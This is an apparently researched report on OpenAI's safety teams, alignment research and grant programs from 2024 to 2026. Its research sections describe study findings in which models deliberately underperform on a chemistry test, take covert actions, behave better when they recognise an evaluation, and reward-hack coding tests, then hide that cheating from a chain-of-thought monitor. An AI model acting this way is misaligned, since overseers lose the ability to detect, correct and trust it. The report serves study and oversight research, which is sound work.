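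The superalignment team very likely got far less compute than its members had reason to expect. Two sets of interviews support this, although the same people may have spoken to both publications, and Leike and Saunders made the same general complaint under their own names. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI as a whole has kept the promise as Kwon described it, which outsiders could check only with a breakdown of the company's compute by project.

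## Safety teams and research at OpenAI, May 2024 to March 2026

When OpenAI broke up the superalignment team in May 2024, it still had three safety groups. John Schulman led Alignment Science, which took over the study of more powerful models. Lilian Weng led Safety Systems, which dealt mainly with models that OpenAI was selling or about to release. Aleksander Madry led Preparedness, which tested models for catastrophic risks. All three leaders had left those jobs by the end of the year. OpenAI also closed two other teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, but it kept publishing alignment research throughout.

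### Preparedness

OpenAI set up Preparedness in October 2023 to find out whether its models could help cause a catastrophe. It listed four kinds of risk for the team to track: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model copying itself and keeping itself running. Preparedness mostly tested the next model due for release, while the superalignment team had been preparing for models that did not exist yet.

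The team's main product was the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that OpenAI first published in December 2023. OpenAI used it to grade each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if every grade was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if every grade was high or below.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and kept only the top two levels. In biology, a model reaches "high" if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. A "high" model needs strong safeguards before release, and a "critical" model also needs them during development. The new version stopped tracking persuasion. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly. OpenAI sets these rules itself,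 and competition is the pressure most likely to lead it to weaken them.

The team's leadership kept changing. In July 2024 Madry moved to what Altman called a very important research project, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng took over "in the meanwhile", according to Reuters (2024). Sources told CNBC that Madry's new job was on AI reasoning (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). The move came less than a week before the senators' letter asking about the compute pledge. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months later, so the project was real, but the company had moved the head of its catastrophic-risk team to capabilities work.

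Quiñonero Candela had also left the post by April 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). He held the job for about five months, then moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this to TNW and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget understood the only change to be that Scandinaro no longer led the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026).

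The two accounts differ less than the headlines did, since both describe separate leaders for separate risks. TNW made a fair argument for that arrangement: people can file warnings with a central risk team that nobody acts on, and specialists do better working next to the engineers. The drawback is that no single team sees every risk or is clearly responsible for deciding to stop a release. TNW also raised the concern that the specialists would sit inside the teams shipping the product. That concern is weaker if they all report to the head of safety, as OpenAI says they do.

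### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after OpenAI confirmed the end of its superalignment team, its board formed a Safety and Security Committee. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it with fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, who thus sat on a committee that oversaw him. Madry, Weng, Schulman and two other senior employees were also members.

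OpenAI fixed this in September, when Altman left the committee, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). The new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

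All four members were OpenAI directors, so "independent" meant independent of management. The committee also relied on management's briefings, which was awkward because the previous board had fired Altman for not being candid with it.

The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public mission against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in the corporation.

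In an open letter, former employees and outside experts had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block an earlier version of the plan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* lists safeguards they feared losing: the legal priority of the nonprofit's mission over profit, the board's enforceable duty to that mission, and a cap on investors' returns that sent any excess to the nonprofit.

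OpenAI removed the cap, but the attorneys general obtained conditions that preserved more of the rest than the letter's signers had feared:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can order safeguards, or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
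- Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he can attend as an observer.

This gave the committee more formal authority than it had in 2024, but the two boards began with the same members apart from Kolter, so the Foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The conditions also concern how OpenAI develops and releases models, and don't require it to spend a set amount on safety research or keep any particular team.

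### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had run its policy research and then the AGI Readiness team, and his last title was senior adviser for AGI readiness. His teams started OpenAI's program of hiring outsiders to probe its models for dangerous behavior and led work on the first several system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes a model's risks.

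Brundage gave three reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. First, he wanted to publish on more topics than OpenAI would allow. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable for a company, and had helped write OpenAI's, but wrote that "the constraints have become too much." Second, he wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he wrote about AI policy. Third, he had already told the company's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do.

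In another often-quoted line from his post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He was describing readiness in 2024, and he treated whether the company was on track to be ready as a separate and harder question. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, particularly on safety.

The AGI Readiness team closed when Brundage left. The economic research group, which had recently split from the team, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members went to various teams, and Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. OpenAI did not publish the size of AGI Readiness.

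Some of the work was lost despite the reassignments. Rosie Campbell, who later testified about the new board's lack of safety experience, left soon afterwards. She had studied tests for dangerous capabilities, the possibility of digital sentience, and ways to govern AI agents. She told colleagues that she could no longer see a place for herself at OpenAI doing that kind of work. Her account is stronger evidence of a loss to the company than the closure is, because she had the chance to stay.

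Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, during which he had led safety work on product launches and on longer-term AI systems. He explained his reasons in a public post in January 2025, quoted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025): "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside." He argued that no company had a solution to alignment, and that even a company that wanted to be careful would feel pressure from competitors who cut corners. A similar fear led OpenAI to promise in its charter to stop competing in some circumstances.

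### Was Mission Alignment the superalignment team's successor?

The earliest descriptions of the Mission Alignment team don't support The Next Web's label for it, "Superalignment's successor". That label makes the team's closure in February 2026 look like the end of alignment research at OpenAI.

Altman announced Achiam's new role on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving. His note, reproduced in IANS's *3 top OpenAI executives depart as Sam Altman rejigs leadership team* (2024), said that Achiam would work across the company "to ensure that we get all pieces (and culture) right" to succeed at the mission. It did not mention experiments, models or compute. Achiam's biography on the page for OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) describes the job as helping with "defining and evangelizing the mission". Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the first report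 of the team's closure, also describes its purpose as promoting the mission and says it had seven employees.

The mission alignment team was meant to keep the company in line with its mission, while the superalignment team had worked on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that the mission alignment team was there to keep OpenAI's models safe and aligned with human values, which doesn't fit Altman's announcement or OpenAI's own biography of Achiam. The confusion probably comes from the word "alignment" in the team's name.

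Mission Alignment took over some projects from AGI Readiness, not from the superalignment team, whose remaining research had moved to other groups under Schulman four months before Mission Alignment was created. OpenAI's separate alignment team still existed in 2026, and an OpenAI employee publicly defended it that April.

OpenAI called the closure a "routine reorganisation", Panda reported, and moved the staff to other teams without saying which. Achiam became chief futurist. He described the job in OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* as studying how the world will change in response to AI, working with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community. One of their first papers was on international security. Achiam had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

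The closure still matters because Achiam's team was explicitly responsible for asking whether OpenAI was living up to its mission, which is not obviously part of the job of a chief futurist who studies the outside world.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's technical work meanwhile turned to reasoning models, which write out their thinking, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024, and its alignment researchers could now read and train the chain of thought.

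In RLHF, the model never sees the rules it should follow and has to work them out from people's preferences. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of the rules and have it reason about them. The training has four steps:

1. The researchers start with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training. They give it a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, and it reasons about the policy and answers.
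2. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the results. The researchers keep the good ones.
3. They delete the policy from the request and train the model on what remains: the request, the reasoning and the answer. Since the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in front of it, the model has to learn them.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that knows the policy but sees only the model's answers. If the grader scored the reasoning as well, the model might learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

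Nobody has to write sample answers by hand, and OpenAI doesn't have to paste the policy into every conversation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that pasting it in would make each conversation much longer.

In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a user wants an adult website to use payment methods that the police can't trace. The user writes the request in a simple cipher and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the trick, recalls the policy on helping with crime and refuses. A model that had only learned to avoid certain wording could easily have missed the encoded request.

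The tests measured both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, because a model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything. One test used known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, and scored each model on the 10% that worked best against it. The other used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and refused fewer harmless questions. Safety training done only in plain English also carried over to other languages and to encoded requests.

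These results show how well a model follows a written policy when a user asks for something harmful. They provide little evidence about how a model behaves when breaking a rule would serve its own goals.

Researchers outside OpenAI have built on its deliberative alignment method in projects about the right size for a small research group. OpenAI had not released its policies or training data in usable form, so *STAR-1* (2025) set out policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the public usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and introduced a training set of about 1,000 examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* used strong reasoning models to teach weaker ones, and traced some of the remaining unsafe behavior to the weaker model's original training.

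### Training against scheming

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI models for deception, tried deliberative alignment on a harder problem, *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model would try to hide its scheming, so the researchers looked for what they called *covert actions*, which are easier to observe, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

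In one scenario, a model comes across a document saying that OpenAI won't release models that score too well in chemistry, and then has to take a chemistry test. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes reasoned that it should get questions wrong on purpose, and then did so.

The researchers wrote a short set of principles, starting with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception, and trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to reason about them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) then measured covert actions in 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios, chosen to be very different from the training examples.

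| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

o3's rate of misbehavior fell from about one run in eight to one in 250. The scenarios tempt the model to misbehave, so neither rate shows how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. The researchers still found misbehavior when they looked harder.

The bigger problem is that the models often recognized the tests. Their reasoning sometimes included explicit statements that the situation looked like an evaluation, and these became more common after the training. For example, suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in one it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 20% of tests, the researchers will measure a rate of 8%. If training only raises its recognition of tests to 90%, the measured rate will fall to 1%, even though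 the model is no more honest than before.

To check whether awareness of testing affected the results, Schoen and colleagues varied how much reason the models had to think they were being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when they had more reason to think so, and more when they had less. The researchers could not rule out that this effect explained part of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, but nobody knows how much it does explain.

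Apollo needed unusual access for this work, which API credits alone would not have provided. OpenAI shows its customers only summaries of its commercial models' reasoning, but Apollo's researchers could read the original reasoning. They could also study a model that OpenAI had retrained for the purpose.

### Reading a model's reasoning

If a model plans its misbehavior in writing, a second model can read the plan and flag it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this method on a reasoning model that it was training to write code. In another case of reward hacking, the model had found ways to pass the tests of its code without solving the problem, such as making the program quit before the tests ran. It often stated its intention plainly in its reasoning.

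GPT-4o, a weaker model, served as the monitor. It caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the model's actions. This was an encouraging sign that a weak supervisor can oversee a stronger system, a problem the superalignment team had studied, since GPT-4o only had to read the stronger model's reasoning.

Baker and colleagues then tried punishing the model whenever the monitor found a bad intention. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. They recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning, even though some unpleasant thoughts will remain in it. Step four of deliberative alignment hides the reasoning from the grader for the same reason.

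In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from several competing companies, supported this position and called readable reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The opportunity is fragile because nothing forces a model to keep its reasoning in plain English or to write down everything that affects its answer. Six of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, including Madry, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and research chief Mark Chen. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, then at other organizations, later joined OpenAI, which dismissed all three in October 2026.

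In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from its reasoning. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer could therefore have similar ability to a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it would cost more to run. OpenAI called this extra cost a "monitorability tax", and it is unclear whether any company will accept it if a competitor doesn't.

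Outsiders can do some of this research too. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and whose full reasoning is visible. But researchers still need OpenAI's help to find out whether the reasoning of its newest commercial models is becoming harder to read.

### Confessions

Another approach is to ask the model what it did. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to report, after its answer, which instructions it had received and whether it had followed them.

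The method depends on keeping the two rewards separate. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession can lower the score for the answer. If the model cheats on a coding task and fools the code grader, it keeps that reward whether or not it admits to cheating, and admitting it earns a further reward. Lying about it would gain the model nothing, as long as the confession grader can usually tell an honest confession from a false one.

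In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed more than a fifth of its violations.

Confessions help find problems during training and testing, and they don't require the model's reasoning to stay readable. They don't prevent misbehavior, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. A scheming model might also lie in its confession, and these tests weren't designed to rule that out.

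OpenAI started a blog for alignment research in late 2025. Its first post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. The post says that OpenAI has dedicated research teams for alignment and safety, and that its Alignment and Safety Systems teams were hiring. It emphasizes AI capable of improving itself.

### What the closures say about research effort

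The best available figure for the loss of staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained in August. He described people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but did not offer a different number.

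Kokotajlo's count follows one group of people and doesn't include anyone hired to replace them or those who worked on the safety of current models. He also said some former superalignment team members had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. So his figures are good evidence that OpenAI lost many experienced people quickly, but they don't show how many people worked on alignment there a year later. OpenAI doesn't publish that number or how much compute those people use.

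Published research is an imperfect guide to the effect of the closures. Papers come out months after the work, so those from the summer of 2024 are almost no evidence of what changed. In June 2024, for example, OpenAI published a method for finding millions of recognizable concepts inside GPT-4, with Sutskever and Leike as co-authors, though both had left. The anti-scheming study and the confessions paper, both from late 2025, used models that did not exist when the superalignment team closed, so OpenAI must have given people time and compute for substantial new alignment research after May 2024. The papers don't show whether it spent more or less than before.

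Work that might embarrass OpenAI is even harder to judge from the company's publications. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. Brundage also complained, more mildly, about constraints on publishing. A steady flow of papers on training methods doesn't contradict either account, because such papers rarely criticize the company.

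That kind of criticism may be easier from outside OpenAI. Brundage expected to do better policy research after leaving, even though he would know less about the newest models. He thought leaving was less often an advantage for safety and security research.

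## Money and access for outside researchers before April 2026

OpenAI started paying outsiders to work on AI eight years before it announced the Safety Fellowship. Its early programs taught people machine learning and sometimes led to a job. From 2023 it also paid for research on particular questions through programs such as Superalignment Fast Grants, which included a fellowship for graduate students.

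### Scholars, Fellows and residents

In March 2018, OpenAI announced the Scholars program (OpenAI, 2018). It offered six to ten people from underrepresented groups a stipend and a mentor to study deep learning for three months. Each had to publish an open-source project. All eight members of the first class finished, and OpenAI reported that they were going on to work or teach in the field, some at OpenAI.

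The second class had eight places for 550 applicants, according to an OpenAI post quoted in PulseAugur's *OpenAI cultivates AI talent through Scholars and Fellows programs*. OpenAI paid each participant $7,500 a month for three months, or $22,500 in total. OpenAI (2019) announced the third class in October 2019. It also had eight places but ran for four months.

The Fellows program, also from 2018, was closer to an apprenticeship, with fellows spending six months doing AI research at OpenAI. The Residency later replaced both programs and gave researchers and engineers from other fields a route to a full-time job at the company. The 2026 fellowship also offers a stipend and a mentor for a fixed term, but the earlier programs weren't specifically about safety, and their fellows and residents worked inside OpenAI.

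### The programs of 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit launched *Democratic inputs to AI* on 25 May 2023. It offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries. OpenAI later published the teams' code.

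OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the teams found people's opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, so a single survey could be a poor basis for a lasting rule. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people. A team from Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech recognition software worked poorly in Filipino languages.

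Several teams looked for rules that opposing groups could both accept. A rule supported by 90% of one party and 30% of another party of the same size would win a majority vote with 60% support, although most of the second party opposes it. The Collective Dialogues team designed its process to find proposals with strong support in every group. Its guidelines for how an AI assistant should behave, including one on vaccine information, each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions.

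As a result of this grant program for outsiders, OpenAI said it would form an internal "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes.

In June 2023 OpenAI started a $1 million fund for using AI in cybersecurity. It gave out money or API credits in increments of $10,000 and accepted only defensive projects. By March 2025 it had funded 28 projects from more than 1,000 applications, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). If the original $1 million covered all of them, the average grant was about $36,000. OpenAI then added "microgrants", paid entirely in API credits, for quick experiments.

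Some of this work was also relevant to the safety of AI systems. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes a Berkeley lab working on defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A group at Dartmouth was trying to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. Mithril Security, a company that also received a grant, published code and a technical paper on sending data to an AI provider so that even the provider's administrators can't see it.

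In September 2023, OpenAI started the Red Teaming Network, which gave outside experts access to its systems to look for ways to make them misbehave, so that OpenAI could fix the problems. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming network*, the company chose people for each project, and even five hours a year from an expert would be useful. Before the public release of o1, outside red teamers tested the models' resistance to jailbreaks and their handling of requests to plan attacks, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*.

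OpenAI paid members of its red teaming network and did not bar them outright from publishing research, but it required them to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches red teaming network to root out AI risks*. Members could see a model early, but OpenAI decided what they would test and could restrict what they revealed.

The Researcher Access Program is much more open but offers much less. OpenAI gives each successful applicant up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year and work only with its public models. It reviews applications every three months and can take another four weeks to deliver the credits, so someone who just misses a deadline may wait about four months. Researchers studying misuse must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and if OpenAI suspends them for their experiments, they have to appeal.

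Still, researchers can do useful alignment work with credits. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) thanks OpenAI for the GPT-4o credits that made its experiments possible, though it doesn't name the program they came from. In RLHF, developers may ask the people or models comparing answers to follow a list of principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. When two principles favor different answers, or no principle favors either, the judge has to use discretion. The researchers measured how often this happened in safety training data and how judges dealt with it. They found that models trained on the data weighed the principles differently from the human judges. A developer could therefore publish sensible principles without knowing which one its model will prioritize.

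The experiments needed many judgments from a capable model, which credits can buy, but did not require access to GPT-4o's internals or the ability to retrain it.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants* on 14 December 2023, the same day it published the weak-to-strong experiment. The program, a partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on aligning AI smarter than people. University labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. OpenAI wanted work on subjects including weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment.

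Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, with $75,000 for living costs and $75,000 for compute and research. OpenAI generally hoped to pay the compute money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, could decide how to use it. By comparison, the Researcher Access Program offers at most $1,000.

In return, OpenAI asked only for a short progress email every quarter and public results at the end. It invited grant winners to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and planned to hold office hours, so fellows would have had some contact with people who worked on OpenAI's newest models.

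It isn't clear how much of the $10 million was OpenAI's own money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization, but gave no source. According to a note on a talk by Burns, OpenAI had also planned more than $2 million in prizes but moved that money into the grants. The note doesn't specify whether the prize money was part of the $10 million or additional.

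*Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen", gave 18 February 2024 as the deadline for applications. OpenAI promised answers within four weeks, by 17 March. Two months later the superalignment team no longer existed, and by August Aschenbrenner, Sutskever, Leike and Burns, all listed as contributors to the announcement, had left OpenAI. A student who started a one-year fellowship that spring would have spent most of it without the team that set it up.

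Tracing the money to published research is harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) has many authors, and one acknowledges an OpenAI Superalignment grant along with support from Stanford. The paper surveys technical work that could help people govern AI, such as ways to check a company's claims about its models. It finds many basic problems unsolved, including how to let outsiders study a model closely without making it easier to steal. API credits avoid this problem because they don't give researchers such close access.

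That paper is useful, but it had many other funders, and a survey is an odd test of a program meant to produce new experiments. It is very little evidence of what the $10 million achieved. A list of the grants and the papers that came out of each would let readers judge that.

OpenAI announced a smaller program the same month, with grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the effects and safety of agentic AI. Agentic AI systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

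### Programs that other organizations ran

In all the grant programs so far, OpenAI at least helped choose the recipients. It had less control over two funds it shared with other donors.

The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and has more than $10 million. The money came from philanthropic donors and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the fund at first. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one of the fund's purposes was to support independent, standardized tests of what AI models can do and how safe they are. The second group of recipients was selected from more than 100 proposals.

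OpenAI has also supplied API access for an AI safety research program run by Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organizations.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The fund had started in July 2025 with just over £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI's grant made up about a fifth of the new total of £27 million. The fund already had its own selection process, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant did not influence it.

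The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for alignment research funding, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 were funded. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get compute and expert advice.

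Many of the projects are very different from OpenAI's own research. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what happens if developers deliberately make a system forget things. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

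In explaining the grant, OpenAI presented outside research as an addition to its internal research rather than a replacement for it, which is a sensible division of labor. It argued that AI companies are in a "unique position" to do alignment research that depends on their newest models and a lot of compute, which independent researchers often can't do. It also wrote that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage", and that the field needs theories that would still matter if today's methods stop working.

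### How the programs compare

| Program | Money | Awards | What recipients got | Who chose | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars, from 2018 | $7,500 a month each in 2019 | Eight places in each of the first three classes | Stipend and mentor | OpenAI | Open-source projects |
| Fellows and Residency, from 2018 | Pay for about six months | Not known | Work inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Mainly trained staff |
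| Democratic Inputs, May 2023 | $1 million | 10 | $100,000 and practical guidance | OpenAI and outside experts | Code and findings |
| Cybersecurity grants, June 2023 | $1 million at launch | 28 by March 2025 | Money or API credits | OpenAI | Some public code and papers |
| Red Teaming Network, September 2023 | Paid by project | Not known | Early access to some models, with a nondisclosure agreement | OpenAI | Tests that OpenAI could reuse |
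| Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits each | Not known | Public models only | OpenAI | Up to each researcher |
| AI Safety Fund, late 2023 | More than $10 million, shared | At least two groups | Research grants | Fund's managers, at first the Meridian Institute | Not known |
| Fast Grants, December 2023 | $10 million, shared | Between 5 and 100, going by the sizes offered | Money and contact with OpenAI researchers | OpenAI | Recipients had to publish |
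| Agentic AI grants, December 2023 | $10,000 to $100,000 each | Not known | Research grants | OpenAI | Not known |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | £27 million, of which £5.6 million from OpenAI | 60 | Money, sometimes compute and advice | UK institute, reviewers and a board | Too early in April 2026 |

The people with the most access to OpenAI's systems had the least independence. Fellows and residents worked for OpenAI, and red teamers tested what it asked them to test. Researchers on the Alignment Project could pursue ideas that OpenAI had no interest in, but their grants didn't include access to the company's systems. None of these programs clearly combined the freedom to choose a research question, access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish the results.

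### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced a much larger commitment of $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation for health, including cures for diseases, and technical solutions for "AI resilience". OpenAI compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity that developed around the internet to protect hospitals, banks and power grids.

OpenAI didn't say how the $25 billion would be divided, so the amount for AI resilience could be most of it or very little. Resilience is also broader than alignment, which is about making models do what their developers intend. For example, a project to protect hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks could qualify as resilience work without contributing to alignment.

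The announcement of the Foundation's $25 billion pledge gave no deadline for spending the money. Researchers could use it to hire staff only after they had been awarded specific sums and the money had arrived, possibly in installments. Most of the Foundation's wealth was its stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion on paper at the time. To pay out the full pledge, it would have to sell nearly a fifth of that stake or find the money elsewhere.

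The Foundation's first large awards went to other causes. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations through its People-First AI Fund. More than 3,000 had applied, and the recipients included journalism organizations and dance companies, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. Outside advisers reviewed the applications, and the board made the final decisions. The grants were unrestricted and averaged about $195,000, compared with $150,000 for a Superalignment fellow.

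The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced the remaining $9.5 million of that round and a further $50 million for 2026. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) shows that the second $50 million went to 163 nonprofits working in community services, the arts and local journalism. The two rounds total $100 million, or 0.4% of the $25 billion pledge. It isn't clear that they should count toward the pledge, because OpenAI had announced the first round before it made the pledge. Neither the pledge nor the grants were a program for safety research, so neither amount belongs in a total of what OpenAI had spent on outside safety researchers by April 2026.

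### Did outside funding grow as the internal teams closed?

Before OpenAI closed its superalignment team in May 2024, it had announced or joined four safety and security funds worth at least $22 million in total: Democratic Inputs, the cybersecurity grants, the AI Safety Fund and Fast Grants. It closed its AGI Readiness team that October without starting a comparable fund for alignment. The next such fund it joined was the Alignment Project in February 2026, 26 months after it announced Fast Grants. These dates don't show a steady shift from internal teams to outside grants.

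OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the same month. Grants for work on learning theory or economics would not replace the work of that team, which promoted the company's mission.

OpenAI's own spending is harder to track because the totals include other donors' money. If Schmidt Futures supplied at least half of the $10 million for Fast Grants, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million, and the $7.5 million it gave in 2026 was an increase. If OpenAI supplied most of the $10 million, its contribution may have fallen. A published breakdown of the Fast Grants money would show which is true.

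These sums are small compared with what OpenAI had promised its own researchers. The four early funds and the 2026 grant total about $30 million, including other donors' shares. That is about 3% of the $1 billion or more that Farrow and Marantz thought the compute pledged to the superalignment team could be worth, so grants on this scale could not have paid for that team's planned research.

OpenAI also began funding outsiders before the superalignment team existed. It launched Democratic Inputs and the cybersecurity grants in the weeks before it announced the team on 5 July 2023, and had started the Scholars program five years earlier. Large grants specifically for alignment began while the team existed, and team members helped create them. These members were recruiting outsiders to work on the same problems for which they were asking OpenAI for more compute.

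## The Safety Fellowship announced on 6 April 2026

With the Safety Fellowship, OpenAI returned to paying individual researchers directly, as it had paid graduate students through Superalignment Fast Grants. The fellowship adds mentors from OpenAI's staff and a place to work in Berkeley. OpenAI intends the pilot to support independent safety and alignment research and to "develop the next generation of talent".

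### The terms

The program runs for 21 weeks, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, four weeks after they opened, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. A fellow from abroad who was notified on that date would have had about seven weeks to get a visa and move.

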